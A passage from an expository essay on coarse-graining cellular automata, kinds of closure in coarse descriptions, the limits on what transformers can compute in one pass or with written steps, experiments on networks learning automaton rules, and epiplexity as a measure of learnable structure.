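The count of 240 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that irreducible processes can be predictable at a coarse level. They treat rule 110 as irreducible because it is universal, but universality does not imply irreducibility, as the previous section explained. Rule 110 is also the only elementary rule they had a proof of universality for, and the simple rule they found for it is rule 0. They suggest a better example in principle, an automaton in which each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves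 a simple rule, but only because the letters never affect the digits.

A universal automaton with 14 cell values is a more informative case. Grouping its cells in pairs reduces it to a rule that copies four coarse values unchanged, provided the entries left blank in the original rule table are filled in suitably. The coarse row records three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything that happens between them.

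Rule 184 can be read as a model of traffic, where a 1 is a car, a 0 is an empty stretch of road, and each car moves right whenever the place ahead of it is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted the cars in each pair of cells, which gives the coarse values 0, 1 and 2. These values roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, and they follow a rule of their own.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. The table of results for large blocks is enormous, but it contains many regularities because the short original rule generates all of it. With blocks of two cells, they found a coarse-graining to two values for about a third of the elementary rules, compared with one in 16 million for random tables of the same size. In tests on 10,000 rules at a time, the share with at least one block missing from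 the table's results approached 100% as the blocks grew, but a missing block guarantees only a reduction to rule 0. They obtained similar results with projections that assign each coarse value to half the blocks, but the general claim remains a conjecture.

Measuring how much information coarse-grainings keep is one way to separate informative ones from empty ones. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney used mutual information to relate coarse-grainings to emergent structure, and found that some valid coarse-grainings have high mutual information. Exact coarse rules may be rarer in other automata. In *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata*, Costa and De Melo studied grid models of gases and found it difficult to keep the coarse behaviour deterministic.

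### Three kinds of closure

Many coarse descriptions involve chance, so no rule can give their next state exactly. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of closure that also cover such cases. Here, X is the detailed process and Z is the coarse one.

*Informational closure* means that the past of X gives no information about the future of Z beyond what the past of Z gives:

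I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

The chain with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5 does not have this property. One step after it leaves a, an observer who sees only the merged state has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a comes next. Knowing whether the state is b or c reduces this to 0.73 bits on average. If the probability were 0.3 for both states, knowing which one the chain is in would not reduce the uncertainty.

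To test for *causal closure*, we group the detailed pasts of X by what they imply for the future of Z, then group the coarse pasts of Z in the same way. The description is causally closed if the two sets of groups correspond one to one, so that every difference that matters for the coarse future is visible at the coarse level. Someone who wants to control Z then gains nothing by controlling the detail, provided that X includes everything that affects the outcome.

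A coarse description Z of a process X is *computationally closed* if the causal state of X determines the causal state of Z. We then get the same epsilon-machine whether we merge states in the machine for X or build a new one from the coarse record. The merged chain is not computationally closed either, because X has only three causal states and Z has infinitely many.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. If Z depends only on the present state of X, these two closures also imply computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as a four-state chain shows. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B.

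| State now | Group now | Next state, with equal chance | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 or 2 | A |
| 2 | A | 3 or 4 | B |
| 3 | B | 1 or 2 | A |
| 4 | B | 3 or 4 | B |

If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups looks exactly like fair coin flips. Past groups don't help predict the next one, so there is only one coarse causal state, and the description is computationally closed. But anyone who knows the detailed state can predict the next group with certainty. That knowledge adds one bit of predictive information per step, so the description is not informationally closed.

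This chain is only weakly lumpable, meaning that merging its states gives a Markov chain with fixed probabilities for some starting conditions but not all. If the chain starts in state 1, for example, the next group is certain to be A. A strongly lumpable chain has no such restriction. Rosas and colleagues show that strongly lumpable groupings of a process's causal states give informationally closed descriptions, while weakly lumpable ones may give only computational closure. Informational closure is therefore safer to rely on when a process may start in an unusual condition.

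### A gas in two chambers

The Ehrenfest model, one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, it picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. The detailed state records which chamber each molecule is in. The coarse state is the number z in the left chamber, which changes as follows:

- It falls by one with probability qz/n.
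- It rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n.
- It stays the same with probability 1 − q.

None of these probabilities depends on which molecules are on the left, so the chain is strongly lumpable and has all three kinds of closure. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion detailed states but only 41 coarse ones. If 30 molecules are on the left and q is 0.5, the number on the left falls with probability 0.375 and rises with probability 0.125, whichever 30 they are.

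The description is closed because the molecules are interchangeable. If one of the 40 could never move, the number on the left would no longer predict as well as the full detail. With a single molecule on the left, for example, the number could fall only if that molecule was not the fixed one. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Rosas and colleagues, links closed levels of description to symmetries like this interchangeability.

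A description can be informationally closed without being interesting. If part of a system is pure noise, a description of the noise alone is closed, because nothing in the past helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases by the fact that the description's epsilon-machine has only one state.

One example is the parity of a ring of cells, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. Under rule 150, each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. Each old cell therefore contributes to three new ones, and because three is odd, the parity never changes. The parity of the starting row is also the parity after a trillion steps, so it stores one bit about the start. Under rule 60, each cell contributes to two new ones, so the parity is always 0 after the first step and stores nothing about the start.

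*Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, questions how these closures relate to the idea that emergent phenomena are new. This objection concerns the meaning of "emergence" and does not affect the results about prediction. In practice, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, the epsilon-machine of a large system is hard to estimate from data. Their proofs also assume discrete states and statistics that do not change over time.

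### Learning closed descriptions from data

The searches for coarse cellular automata begin with a known rule. Researchers who have only measurements or simulations must learn both the coarse variables and how they change. They often start with the quantities they care about and add others, called closure variables, until they can predict the future values of the whole set from its current values. In the three-state chain, a bit that records whether the merged state is b or c would be a closure variable. This bit restores closure by bringing back all the detail, so in a large system the aim is to find a few variables that restore closure while leaving most of the detail out.

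*Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics* (2025) finds the extra numbers with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. A model then learns how the chosen quantities and these extra numbers change together. Simulating a large system to produce training data can take a lot of computation, so the method starts from a state of the whole system but simulates only a small patch of it for a short time.

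An ordinary autoencoder can have trouble with identical particles, because listing the same particles in a different order gives it a different input. For 40 particles there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders. *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for learning closure variables that, like the number of molecules in the Ehrenfest model, do not depend on the order. It reports good results for the energy of interacting particles, the mixing of a simulated fluid and the stretching of polymers in videos.

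Learned variables are usually only approximately closed. One check is to train a second model that also receives the full detail. If it predicts the coarse variables better than the first model, the coarse description is missing information that helps predict them. If it doesn't, the description may be closed, or the second model may have failed to use the detail. Even a small difference in accuracy between the two models can matter in a long rollout.

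Researchers would like to describe neural-network training coarsely because following every parameter is impractical. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) requires the coarse state to be sufficient, its equations to be closed, and the compression to be genuine and consistent across scales. The last requirement rules out simply keeping every parameter. The paper tests its equations on a network of finite width and suggests using the framework to build approximate descriptions of more general networks, which may not have exactly closed equations.

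Researchers sometimes compare two independently fitted models of the same coarse variables. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* (2026) compared a neural network with a four-term equation on 3.2 million intervals of held-out data from 56,195 users.

| Compared between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Predicted next value of the two coarse variables | 0.92 and 0.98 |
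| Predicted change over a single interval | 0.72 |
| Average predicted change in each region of the state space | 0.87 |

The first row overstates the agreement because both models start from the same present state, so their predictions of the next one will be close whenever the changes are small. For single intervals, the directions of the predicted changes had an average cosine of only 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Averaging over regions brought the models closer together, but it also removes noise. The neural network captured more of the variation between intervals, while the equation described the population's average movement more accurately. The comparison supports a shared average pattern but is not evidence of closure, because two models can agree and still omit the same relevant detail.

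## How many steps ahead can a trained network compute?

Coarse descriptions can't answer every question about a process. To predict the value of one particular cell under rule 110, for example, a network has to use the full detail, and its number of layers limits how much it can compute in sequence. A transformer with 50 layers runs 50 rounds of attention and MLP computation before it produces a token, whether it is predicting one step of the process or a thousand. Making the layers wider increases the computation in each round but not the number of rounds.

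One round can still cover several steps if the network has room for a large lookup table. To give one cell's value after t steps of an elementary rule, the table needs an entry for every pattern of 2t + 1 cells. That is 2,048 entries for 5 steps, about 2 million for 10 and about 2 trillion for 20.

### What a single pass can compute

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared a single pass through a transformer with a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's size and the depth, which is the longest chain of gates, doesn't grow with the input.

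They proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in TC⁰, provided that the number of bits in its internal numbers grows no faster than log n for an input of n tokens. The argument in outline is:

1. At each position, the MLP reads a fixed number of these values, which together have c log₂ n bits for some constant c. They can take only nᶜ combinations, so a table with nᶜ entries can replace the MLP.
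2. Attention mostly adds up n numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed depth.
3. The number of layers is the same for every input length, so the total depth is too.

*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to transformers that use far more precise numbers than practical networks do. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ when they answer immediately.

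TC⁰ lies inside NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so if a transformer could do it in one pass for every starting row and number of steps, every problem in P would be in TC⁰, and therefore in NC. Most computer scientists think this is impossible. The bound applies only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might still predict rule 110 perfectly on short rows, or be right about most long ones.

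The bound does not rule out long jumps under rule 90, where a cell's value after any number of steps is the XOR of certain starting cells. Threshold gates can compute an XOR in two layers. In the first layer, gate k outputs 1 if at least k of those starting cells are 1. If five cells are 1, gates 1 to 5 output 1, and three of them are odd-numbered and two even-numbered. If four cells are 1, two odd-numbered and two even-numbered gates output 1. The second layer therefore only has to check whether more odd-numbered than even-numbered gates output 1. A network of fixed depth could in principle jump a million steps this way, although training might not produce such a network.

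### How written steps change the limit

A language model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
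|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Problems that include tracking any finite-state machine |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. In the proof, the transformer outputs one token for each step of a Turing machine, recording the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then finds the most recent token that records a symbol written at that position.

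A Turing machine can reproduce a transformer's t written steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps. If a prediction takes a Turing machine a trillion steps, and n² is much smaller than that, a transformer therefore needs on the order of a million written steps or more. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that there is no point at which further written steps stop helping. For example, some problems can be solved with about n²·¹ written steps but not with n².

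A network that writes out intermediate steps can therefore predict rule 110 in principle, but the obvious way to do this is to simulate every step. For a row of 1,000 cells over 1,000 steps, that takes a million tokens, each requiring a full pass through the network.

### Models that carry a state

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, carry a state from one token to the next, so they might seem to get more sequential computation from a longer input. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that these models are also inside TC⁰. In simplified form, each number h in the state changes by the rule

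h′ = ah + b

where a and b depend on the input but not on h. Two updates in a row give a₂a₁h + a₂b₁ + b₂, which has the same form as one update. A parallel computer can therefore combine all the updates without working through them in order.

Tracking shuffled cups is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each token describes a way to rearrange them. A person can follow the cups by updating their order after every token, but no TC⁰ circuit can do this for sequences of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve. *M²RNN* (2026) notes that tracking chess moves and evaluating programs are at least as hard. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* reports that S4 and Mamba performed poorly at state tracking in experiments, and that a small design change lets such models learn it.

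For the cups, however, one can take a shortcut by combining the first two rearrangements into one, the next two into another, and so on, then repeatedly combining the results in pairs. This reduces a million rearrangements to one in 20 rounds. A parallel computer can therefore easily speed up some processes that a fixed-depth network cannot compute.

Nonlinear updates in a recurrent network generally can't be merged like this, so the network's sequential work grows with the input. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also lists repeated layers as a way to get more sequential steps. It proves that diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise over many rounds, stay in TC⁰ if the network in each round is in TC⁰. The theorem concerns problems with a fixed-size answer, but a diffusion model that produces a series of frames has room to store intermediate states among its outputs.

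### Look-ahead experiments

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) measured how many steps ahead small networks could predict on rows of only 20 cells. Each cell's next value depends on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion possible rules. A four-layer transformer was given ten successive rows and predicted a later one. It was tested on rules that never appeared in training.

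The network predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly. Accuracy fell when it had to skip rows, and Burtsev tried several kinds of training to improve it.

| Training task | One row skipped | Two or three rows skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only the later row | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
| Predict the next four rows together | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Predict the later row and the rule | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
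| Predict the later row, with the rule given | nearly 1 | about 0.75 |

Even with the rule in its input (last line), the network could apply it almost perfectly only two times in a row, not three or four, so working out the rule isn't the only difficulty. A table of answers wouldn't have helped much, because each rule needs its own table.

Burtsev suspected that the network had too few layers. In a separate test, networks trained to predict four rows together needed 2 layers to predict the next row accurately, 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth, or about three more layers for each further step. But depth does not explain all the results in the table. The network trained to output the rule reached 0.85, while the one given the rule reached only 0.75, so the second network was probably not at the limit of what four layers can do.

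All the networks did better when they predicted one row at a time and used each prediction as input for the next. This gives the network a new pass through its layers for every step, but an error in one prediction can also affect the ones after it.

### When most cells are right but most rollouts fail

In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) measured how often networks predict a whole rollout without error. They used grids of 8 by 8 cells with opposite edges joined, so that every cell has eight neighbours. A cell's next state depends on its own state and on how many of its neighbours are 1. This gives 18 situations, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, one of which is Conway's Game of Life. Guo and Liu trained the networks on half of the rules and tested them on the other half.

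Each network received eight frames and predicted the next eight, a total of 512 cells. Guo and Liu chose test cases in which the first eight frames showed every situation the prediction required. A perfect predictor could therefore work out everything it needed about an unfamiliar rule.

A convolutional network, which applies the same local computation at every place on the grid, got 96.3% of cells right on unseen rules but completed only 18.9% of rollouts. Training it five times as long made little difference. Standard transformers completed between 25.8% and 85.6% of rollouts, depending on their size, and the best was not the largest.

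High cell accuracy is compatible with poor rollouts because a rollout offers so many chances to fail. If each cell is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the chance that all 512 are right is

0.999⁵¹² ≈ 0.60

so about two rollouts in five contain an error. To get 99% of rollouts right, a network would need a cell accuracy of about 99.998%.

The network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly and got every cell right in 18.9% of rollouts. If its errors had been independent, only about four rollouts in a billion would have been error-free, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the rollouts. Some of the successes were easy, since a predictor that ignored the evidence about the rule still completed 4.1% of rollouts. Cell accuracy alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many rollouts will succeed.

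### Three failures and their repairs

Guo and Liu traced the failures to three places where a network did not bring the right information together. The table shows the share of rollouts completed before and after each repair.

| Network and task | Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Game of Life | Encode rows and columns separately | 39.1% | 100% |
| Transformer, unseen rules | Add each cell's previous neighbourhood to its token | 25.8% | 99.9% |
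| Diffusion model, Game of Life | Finish each frame before starting the next | 42.2% | 99.9% |

A transformer receives the grid as a single line of tokens, so it must identify which tokens represent neighbouring cells. A cell's left neighbour in the previous frame is usually 65 tokens back, but for a cell in the first column it is 57 tokens back, because the grid's edges join. The first transformer used a common method that encodes only the distance between tokens, and 95% of its errors fell on border cells. Encoding the row and column separately removed these errors. This change was less reliable on unseen rules, where it raised a larger transformer's score from 82.6% to 99.3% but did not help the smallest one.

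To infer an unknown rule, a network has to find an earlier cell in the same situation and read what that cell became one frame later. The situation and the outcome are in different frames, and standard networks rarely learned to connect them reliably. Guo and Liu gave each token the 3 by 3 neighbourhood of its cell in the previous frame, so that each token held both the situation and its outcome. This added only 704 parameters to a network of about 166,000, and completed rollouts rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. In a separate comparison that kept the rest of the network fixed, every design that combined adjacent frames completed at least 99.8% of rollouts. Designs that stored single frames completed 87.9% with position information and 15.6% without it.

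At first, the diffusion model generated all eight frames together, so it computed later frames from earlier ones that were still changing. Guo and Liu then kept the same weights and number of passes but finished each frame before using it to compute the next. This made little difference for simulated billiards, where the rate rose from 99.2% to 100%. A ball's position several frames later follows directly from its present position and velocity, whereas a later state in the Game of Life has to be computed through the intermediate states.

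These repairs helped the networks learn a rule and apply it repeatedly, which is different from skipping steps. Guo and Liu tested skipping by showing the diffusion model only some of the frames of the Game of Life. With eight layers and frames finished in order, the model completed 99.1% of rollouts when the frames were two steps apart, but failed on most when they were four steps apart. A cell's state depends on 25 cells two steps earlier and on the whole grid four steps earlier, so calculating it directly becomes much harder. The experiment doesn't show whether a deeper network or different training would succeed.

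### Learning rules that training never showed

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested whether a network can work out a missing part of a rule from its consequences. One of the rules was rule 150, in which each cell becomes the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. Gray hid the result for one of the eight three-cell patterns, such as 111, by never scoring the network's predictions for it.

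Similar examples are misleading, because 011, 101 and 110 all give 0 but 111 gives 1. The only clue to this result is indirect. If the network predicts a 0 after 111, the cells that depend on this prediction are wrong one step later, and training does score many of those cells. Gray confirmed that two steps of data are enough to determine the missing result, but one step is not.

A two-layer transformer found the missing result in 8 of 80 runs with ordinary training, and in 47 of 60 runs with longer training on patterns that had failed at first. On a rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7% on the hidden patterns. No runs succeeded when the network trained on single steps instead. This result is evidence that training on a rollout can teach a network something about a rule that one-step training cannot, at least when the rollout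 passes probabilities from step to step instead of rounding them to 0 or 1.

Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, studied networks that infer a complete rule from the rows they have just seen, with no further training. In theory, the first layer of their two-layer transformers can gather each cell's neighbourhood, and the second can find earlier cells with the same neighbourhood and copy what followed. On unseen deterministic rules, the trained networks got at least 99.99% of cells right in rollouts. Blocking attention to the cells that the theory identifies made predictions worse, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect, which supports the proposed mechanism. The paper reports cell accuracy and not the share of flawless rollouts, but if errors were independent, 99.99% accuracy would still leave about 95% of 512-cell rollouts free of errors.

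One of their unseen test rules was rule 110, a universal automaton. Two layers were enough to continue it because the network computed one row at a time. The results of Gray and of Kazemian and colleagues are therefore evidence about learning rules. Neither experiment required a network to reach a later row without computing the rows in between.

### Wolfram's argument about what AI can predict

Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that irreducibility permanently limits what AI can predict. A neural network is itself a computation, so in his view it is no more sophisticated than many natural processes and cannot systematically jump ahead of them. He accepts that an AI could predict a cellular automaton by running its rule.

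Wolfram illustrated the argument with a convolutional network of 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters. It trained on 32 million examples of one cellular automaton, each 64 cells wide, and learned to continue the pattern. The network was mostly right where the behaviour was simple, but often got only the general appearance right where it was complicated. He reports a similar result for three bodies moving under gravity, and he counts the failure as further evidence that their motion is irreducible.

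A network's failure is weak evidence of irreducibility, because it can have other causes. Guo and Liu's standard networks failed to predict even one step of rules with only 18 entries, then succeeded after small changes to their inputs. A network may also have too few layers. At about three layers per step, as in Burtsev's experiment, 59 layers would cover only about 20 steps in one pass. The problem of the five cups shows that a process may have a parallel shortcut that no network of fixed depth can use. Rule 90 would be a useful control, because a network that failed on it would have missed a known shortcut.

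The theorems about TC⁰ support a narrower conclusion than Wolfram's. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer can exactly predict a P-complete process in one pass on every long input. This depends only on that unproved assumption, whereas Wolfram's argument depends on a broad hypothesis about natural processes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, which argues that many important problems need long chains of computation, acknowledges that a parallel method may still solve most cases that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximation.

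Wolfram also allows for partial prediction. He expects every irreducible process to have infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that a shortcut can predict, and he thinks AI may find some that people have missed. His example is protein folding, where a network can predict a protein's overall shape without predicting the exact position of every atom. He also expects different kinds of network to find different pockets, because each kind captures some regularities more easily than others.

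## What can a learner with limited computation extract from a process?

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string of bits. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, the output has at most 128 bits of entropy, because the seed determines all of it. Yet no known fast method can distinguish a good generator's output from a million coin flips.

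Conway's Game of Life is also a short program. A live cell (a 1) stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. From a random start, the grid develops recognisable objects, such as blocks that never change and gliders that travel diagonally. An observer can learn how these objects behave.

Entropy and algorithmic complexity do not distinguish noise from learnable structure. Running a deterministic program cannot raise the entropy of data, and can raise its algorithmic complexity by at most about the length of the program. Neither measure depends on how long a computation takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures that depend on the observer's computing time. Time-bounded entropy measures apparent randomness, and epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity") measures the structure that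 the observer can extract.

### Separating structure from apparent randomness

Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to a set of data X, and generate samples from those probabilities, within a time limit T. For each program P, add its length |P| in bits to the average code length of the data under its probabilities:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Both measures come from the program for which the sum of the program's length and the data's code length is smallest. The program's length is the epiplexity, and the data's code length is the time-bounded entropy.

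Suppose that, for the coin that repeats its last face with probability 0.9, a program treating the flips as fair is 100 bits long and one that uses the previous flip is 150 bits long. For 1,000 flips, the program and encoded flips together take 1,100 bits with the first program and about 620 with the second, so the epiplexity is 150 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 470. For 50 flips, the totals are 150 and about 174 bits. The fair-coin program now gives the smaller total, because the longer program saves only about 26 bits in encoding the flips, less than the 50 bits it adds in length.

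A program with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds of the pseudorandom generator and give probability only to the strings they produce, which would reduce the output's code length to about 128 bits. No fast program can do this if the generator is secure. At most one random string in 1,024 can have a code at least 10 bits shorter than itself, so a fast program that often found such codes for the generator's output would distinguish that output from random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time sees almost a full bit of entropy per output bit and almost no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

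Their guarantee about structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, they prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. The evidence that real data contain far more structure than this comes from trained networks.

### Estimating both quantities from training

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. They train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and, at each computing budget, look for the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the code length of the data. A network's loss on new data gives the code length, but the network's own length is harder to measure. Listing all the parameters overstates that length, because a huge network trained on a few examples has learned very little.

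A quick estimate adds up how far the loss was above its final value at each point in training. If a network's loss on the coin with memory falls steadily from 1 bit per flip to 0.47 over 1,000 flips, the estimate is about 265 bits. The estimate is large only if the loss keeps improving for a long time. It is zero for random data, where the loss curve is flat, and small for simple data, where the loss drops steeply and soon levels off.

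This estimate relies on encoding the training data while the network learns. A decoder that repeats the training recovers both the data and the network, so subtracting the code length of the data under the final network from the total should leave the length of the network. But both code lengths are only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the resulting program runs within the time limit.

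Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, add that the estimate does not provide a code from which anyone could recover the network. This is not independent criticism, since three researchers worked on both papers. They propose a method that does provide one:

1. A teacher network trains on real data.
2. A student network generates a numbered list of random samples from its own predictions.
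3. The encoder chooses one of them by a procedure that makes the choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and records its number.
4. The student trains on the chosen sample, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the student's starting weights, the training settings and the recorded numbers can repeat the training, so these describe the trained student completely. Apart from a small overhead, recording each choice takes as many bits as the extra bits needed to encode the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities rather than the teacher's own. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, this is 0.53 bits per flip. Once the two agree, recording a choice takes almost no bits, whereas recording the actual flip would still take 0.47 bits.

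The loss-curve estimate is usually several times larger than the teacher–student estimate. The two estimates ranked data sets similarly in tests by Finzi and colleagues, who don't guarantee this for other data. In their experience, the teacher–student method takes 2 to 10 times as long. Qiu and colleagues calculate that it needs about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

Both estimates use one type of network and one training method as a substitute for all possible programs. If training doesn't find a shortcut for predicting the data, the estimate counts predictable data as random.

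### Simple, random-looking and complex rules

Finzi and colleagues applied the teacher–student method to three elementary cellular automata. They gave transformers with one to nine layers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. To exclude each automaton's early behaviour, they produced the starting rows by running the rule for 1,000 steps from a random row.

| Rule | A cell's next value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
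|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | low | low |
| 30 | left ⊕ (centre OR right) | high | low |
| 54 | centre ⊕ (left OR right) | medium | high |

Under rule 15, each step moves the row one place to the right and swaps its 0s and 1s. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out, so the answer is the starting row moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly.

Rules 30 and 54 apply the same two operations to different cells. The networks made no progress on rule 30, but on rule 54, a class 4 rule with gliders, the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased. The length of the program that generates the data is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can learn from that data.

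The result for rule 30 depends on the number of steps. In another experiment, a transformer predicted eight steps of rule 30 about as well as possible, but did worse when it had to recover the earlier row from the later one. For a learner with enough time to run all 48 steps, epiplexity would still be low, because the rule is short, but time-bounded entropy would fall to almost zero.

### Objects in place of simulation

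A learner that lacks the time to simulate a process may need a longer program than the one that produced the data. In the Game of Life, a glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. A predictor that stores this fact can place a lone glider 4,000 steps ahead by moving it 1,000 cells diagonally, instead of updating the grid 4,000 times. But it also needs descriptions of other objects and of what happens when they collide. This catalogue is far longer than the game's rule, but using it takes far less time. It can leave out rare objects and still be useful, unlike an exact coarse-graining, because the predictor only has to give good probabilities.

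Finzi and colleagues tested this idea on rule 54, with the target row 64 steps ahead. One group of transformers predicted the final row directly. Another group wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all, so each prediction covered only four steps. The total code length included the bits needed to encode the extra rows.

With a small computing budget, the direct networks gave the smaller total, and their epiplexity at first rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out 2, 4 or 8 rows gave no advantage, perhaps because each prediction still covered too many steps for the extra rows to be worth the computation.

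Finzi and colleagues interpret the rise as networks learning more kinds of gliders and collisions, and the drop as a switch to running the rule. The code lengths fit this account but are indirect evidence, because Finzi and colleagues did not look for representations of gliders inside the networks. They consider the drop unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data, where simulating the underlying physics is infeasible.

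They use the same idea to define emergence. Suppose two observers predict a process, and one has less computing time than the other. The process is "epiplexity-emergent" if both need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the observer with less time needs an increasingly longer program than the other to predict many steps as the system grows. The Game of Life seems to qualify, because larger grids have room for more kinds of objects, but nobody has proved it.

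A predictor can also need a larger program because it has to infer something that the generating program already had. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting cells from the network. The generating program only runs the rule and deletes those cells, but the network has to infer them from the part of the later row it has already seen. The networks reached the best possible loss, one bit for each hidden cell. As the number of hidden cells increased, epiplexity rose and the computation needed grew exponentially, as it would if the networks were checking every combination (32 for five cells).

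In another experiment, the network received part of the table of transition probabilities for a random Markov chain with eight symbols, followed by a sequence from that chain. It learned to use the probabilities it was given and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when the network needed both methods than when the table was complete or entirely missing.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner is given the simulator's code. This is a limitation because some of the measured structure may reflect the work of discovering a rule that someone could have supplied. But the code helps only if the learner has time to run it. For example, Rule 54 takes eight bits to write down, but a learner that knows the rule and cannot run it for 64 steps would still benefit from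 a catalogue of gliders.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already made information depend on the observer. They choose a family V of allowed predictors and ask how much an observation X helps the best of them to predict Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y) is the shortest average code length for Y that any predictor in the family can achieve without X, and H_V(Y|X) is the shortest when the predictor can use X. If the family contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

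Suppose X is two random bits and Y is their XOR. The mutual information between X and Y is one bit, because X determines Y. But in logistic regression, the predicted probability that Y = 1 rises with a weighted sum of the inputs. No choice of weights does better than predicting 50% in every case, so the usable information for logistic regression is zero. If we compute the XOR beforehand and supply it as a third input, the usable information rises to one bit.

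Mutual information can never rise in this way. Xu and colleagues describe the increase in usable information as information created by computation, and give the example of decrypting a secret message. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that such processing only makes existing information more usable. The second description is less likely to mislead, because the encrypted message already determined the plain text.

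Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. An ordinary computer can multiply two large primes quickly, but no known method lets it recover them quickly from the product. For a family of fast predictors, the primes therefore give much more usable information about the product than the product gives about them.

The linear probes of earlier sections measure something similar to usable information. Xu and colleagues show that, for a family of linear predictors with fixed Gaussian errors, usable information is proportional to R². *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

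Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information when the data have many dimensions. If the family of predictors is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N with N examples. But Finzi and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't count the time it takes to find the best predictor. It also doesn't count the length of that predictor. It is closer to time-bounded entropy than to epiplexity.

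### Does more structure mean better generalisation?

Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity is "not a guarantee" of generalisation to a particular task. It measures how much structure a network extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to the task.

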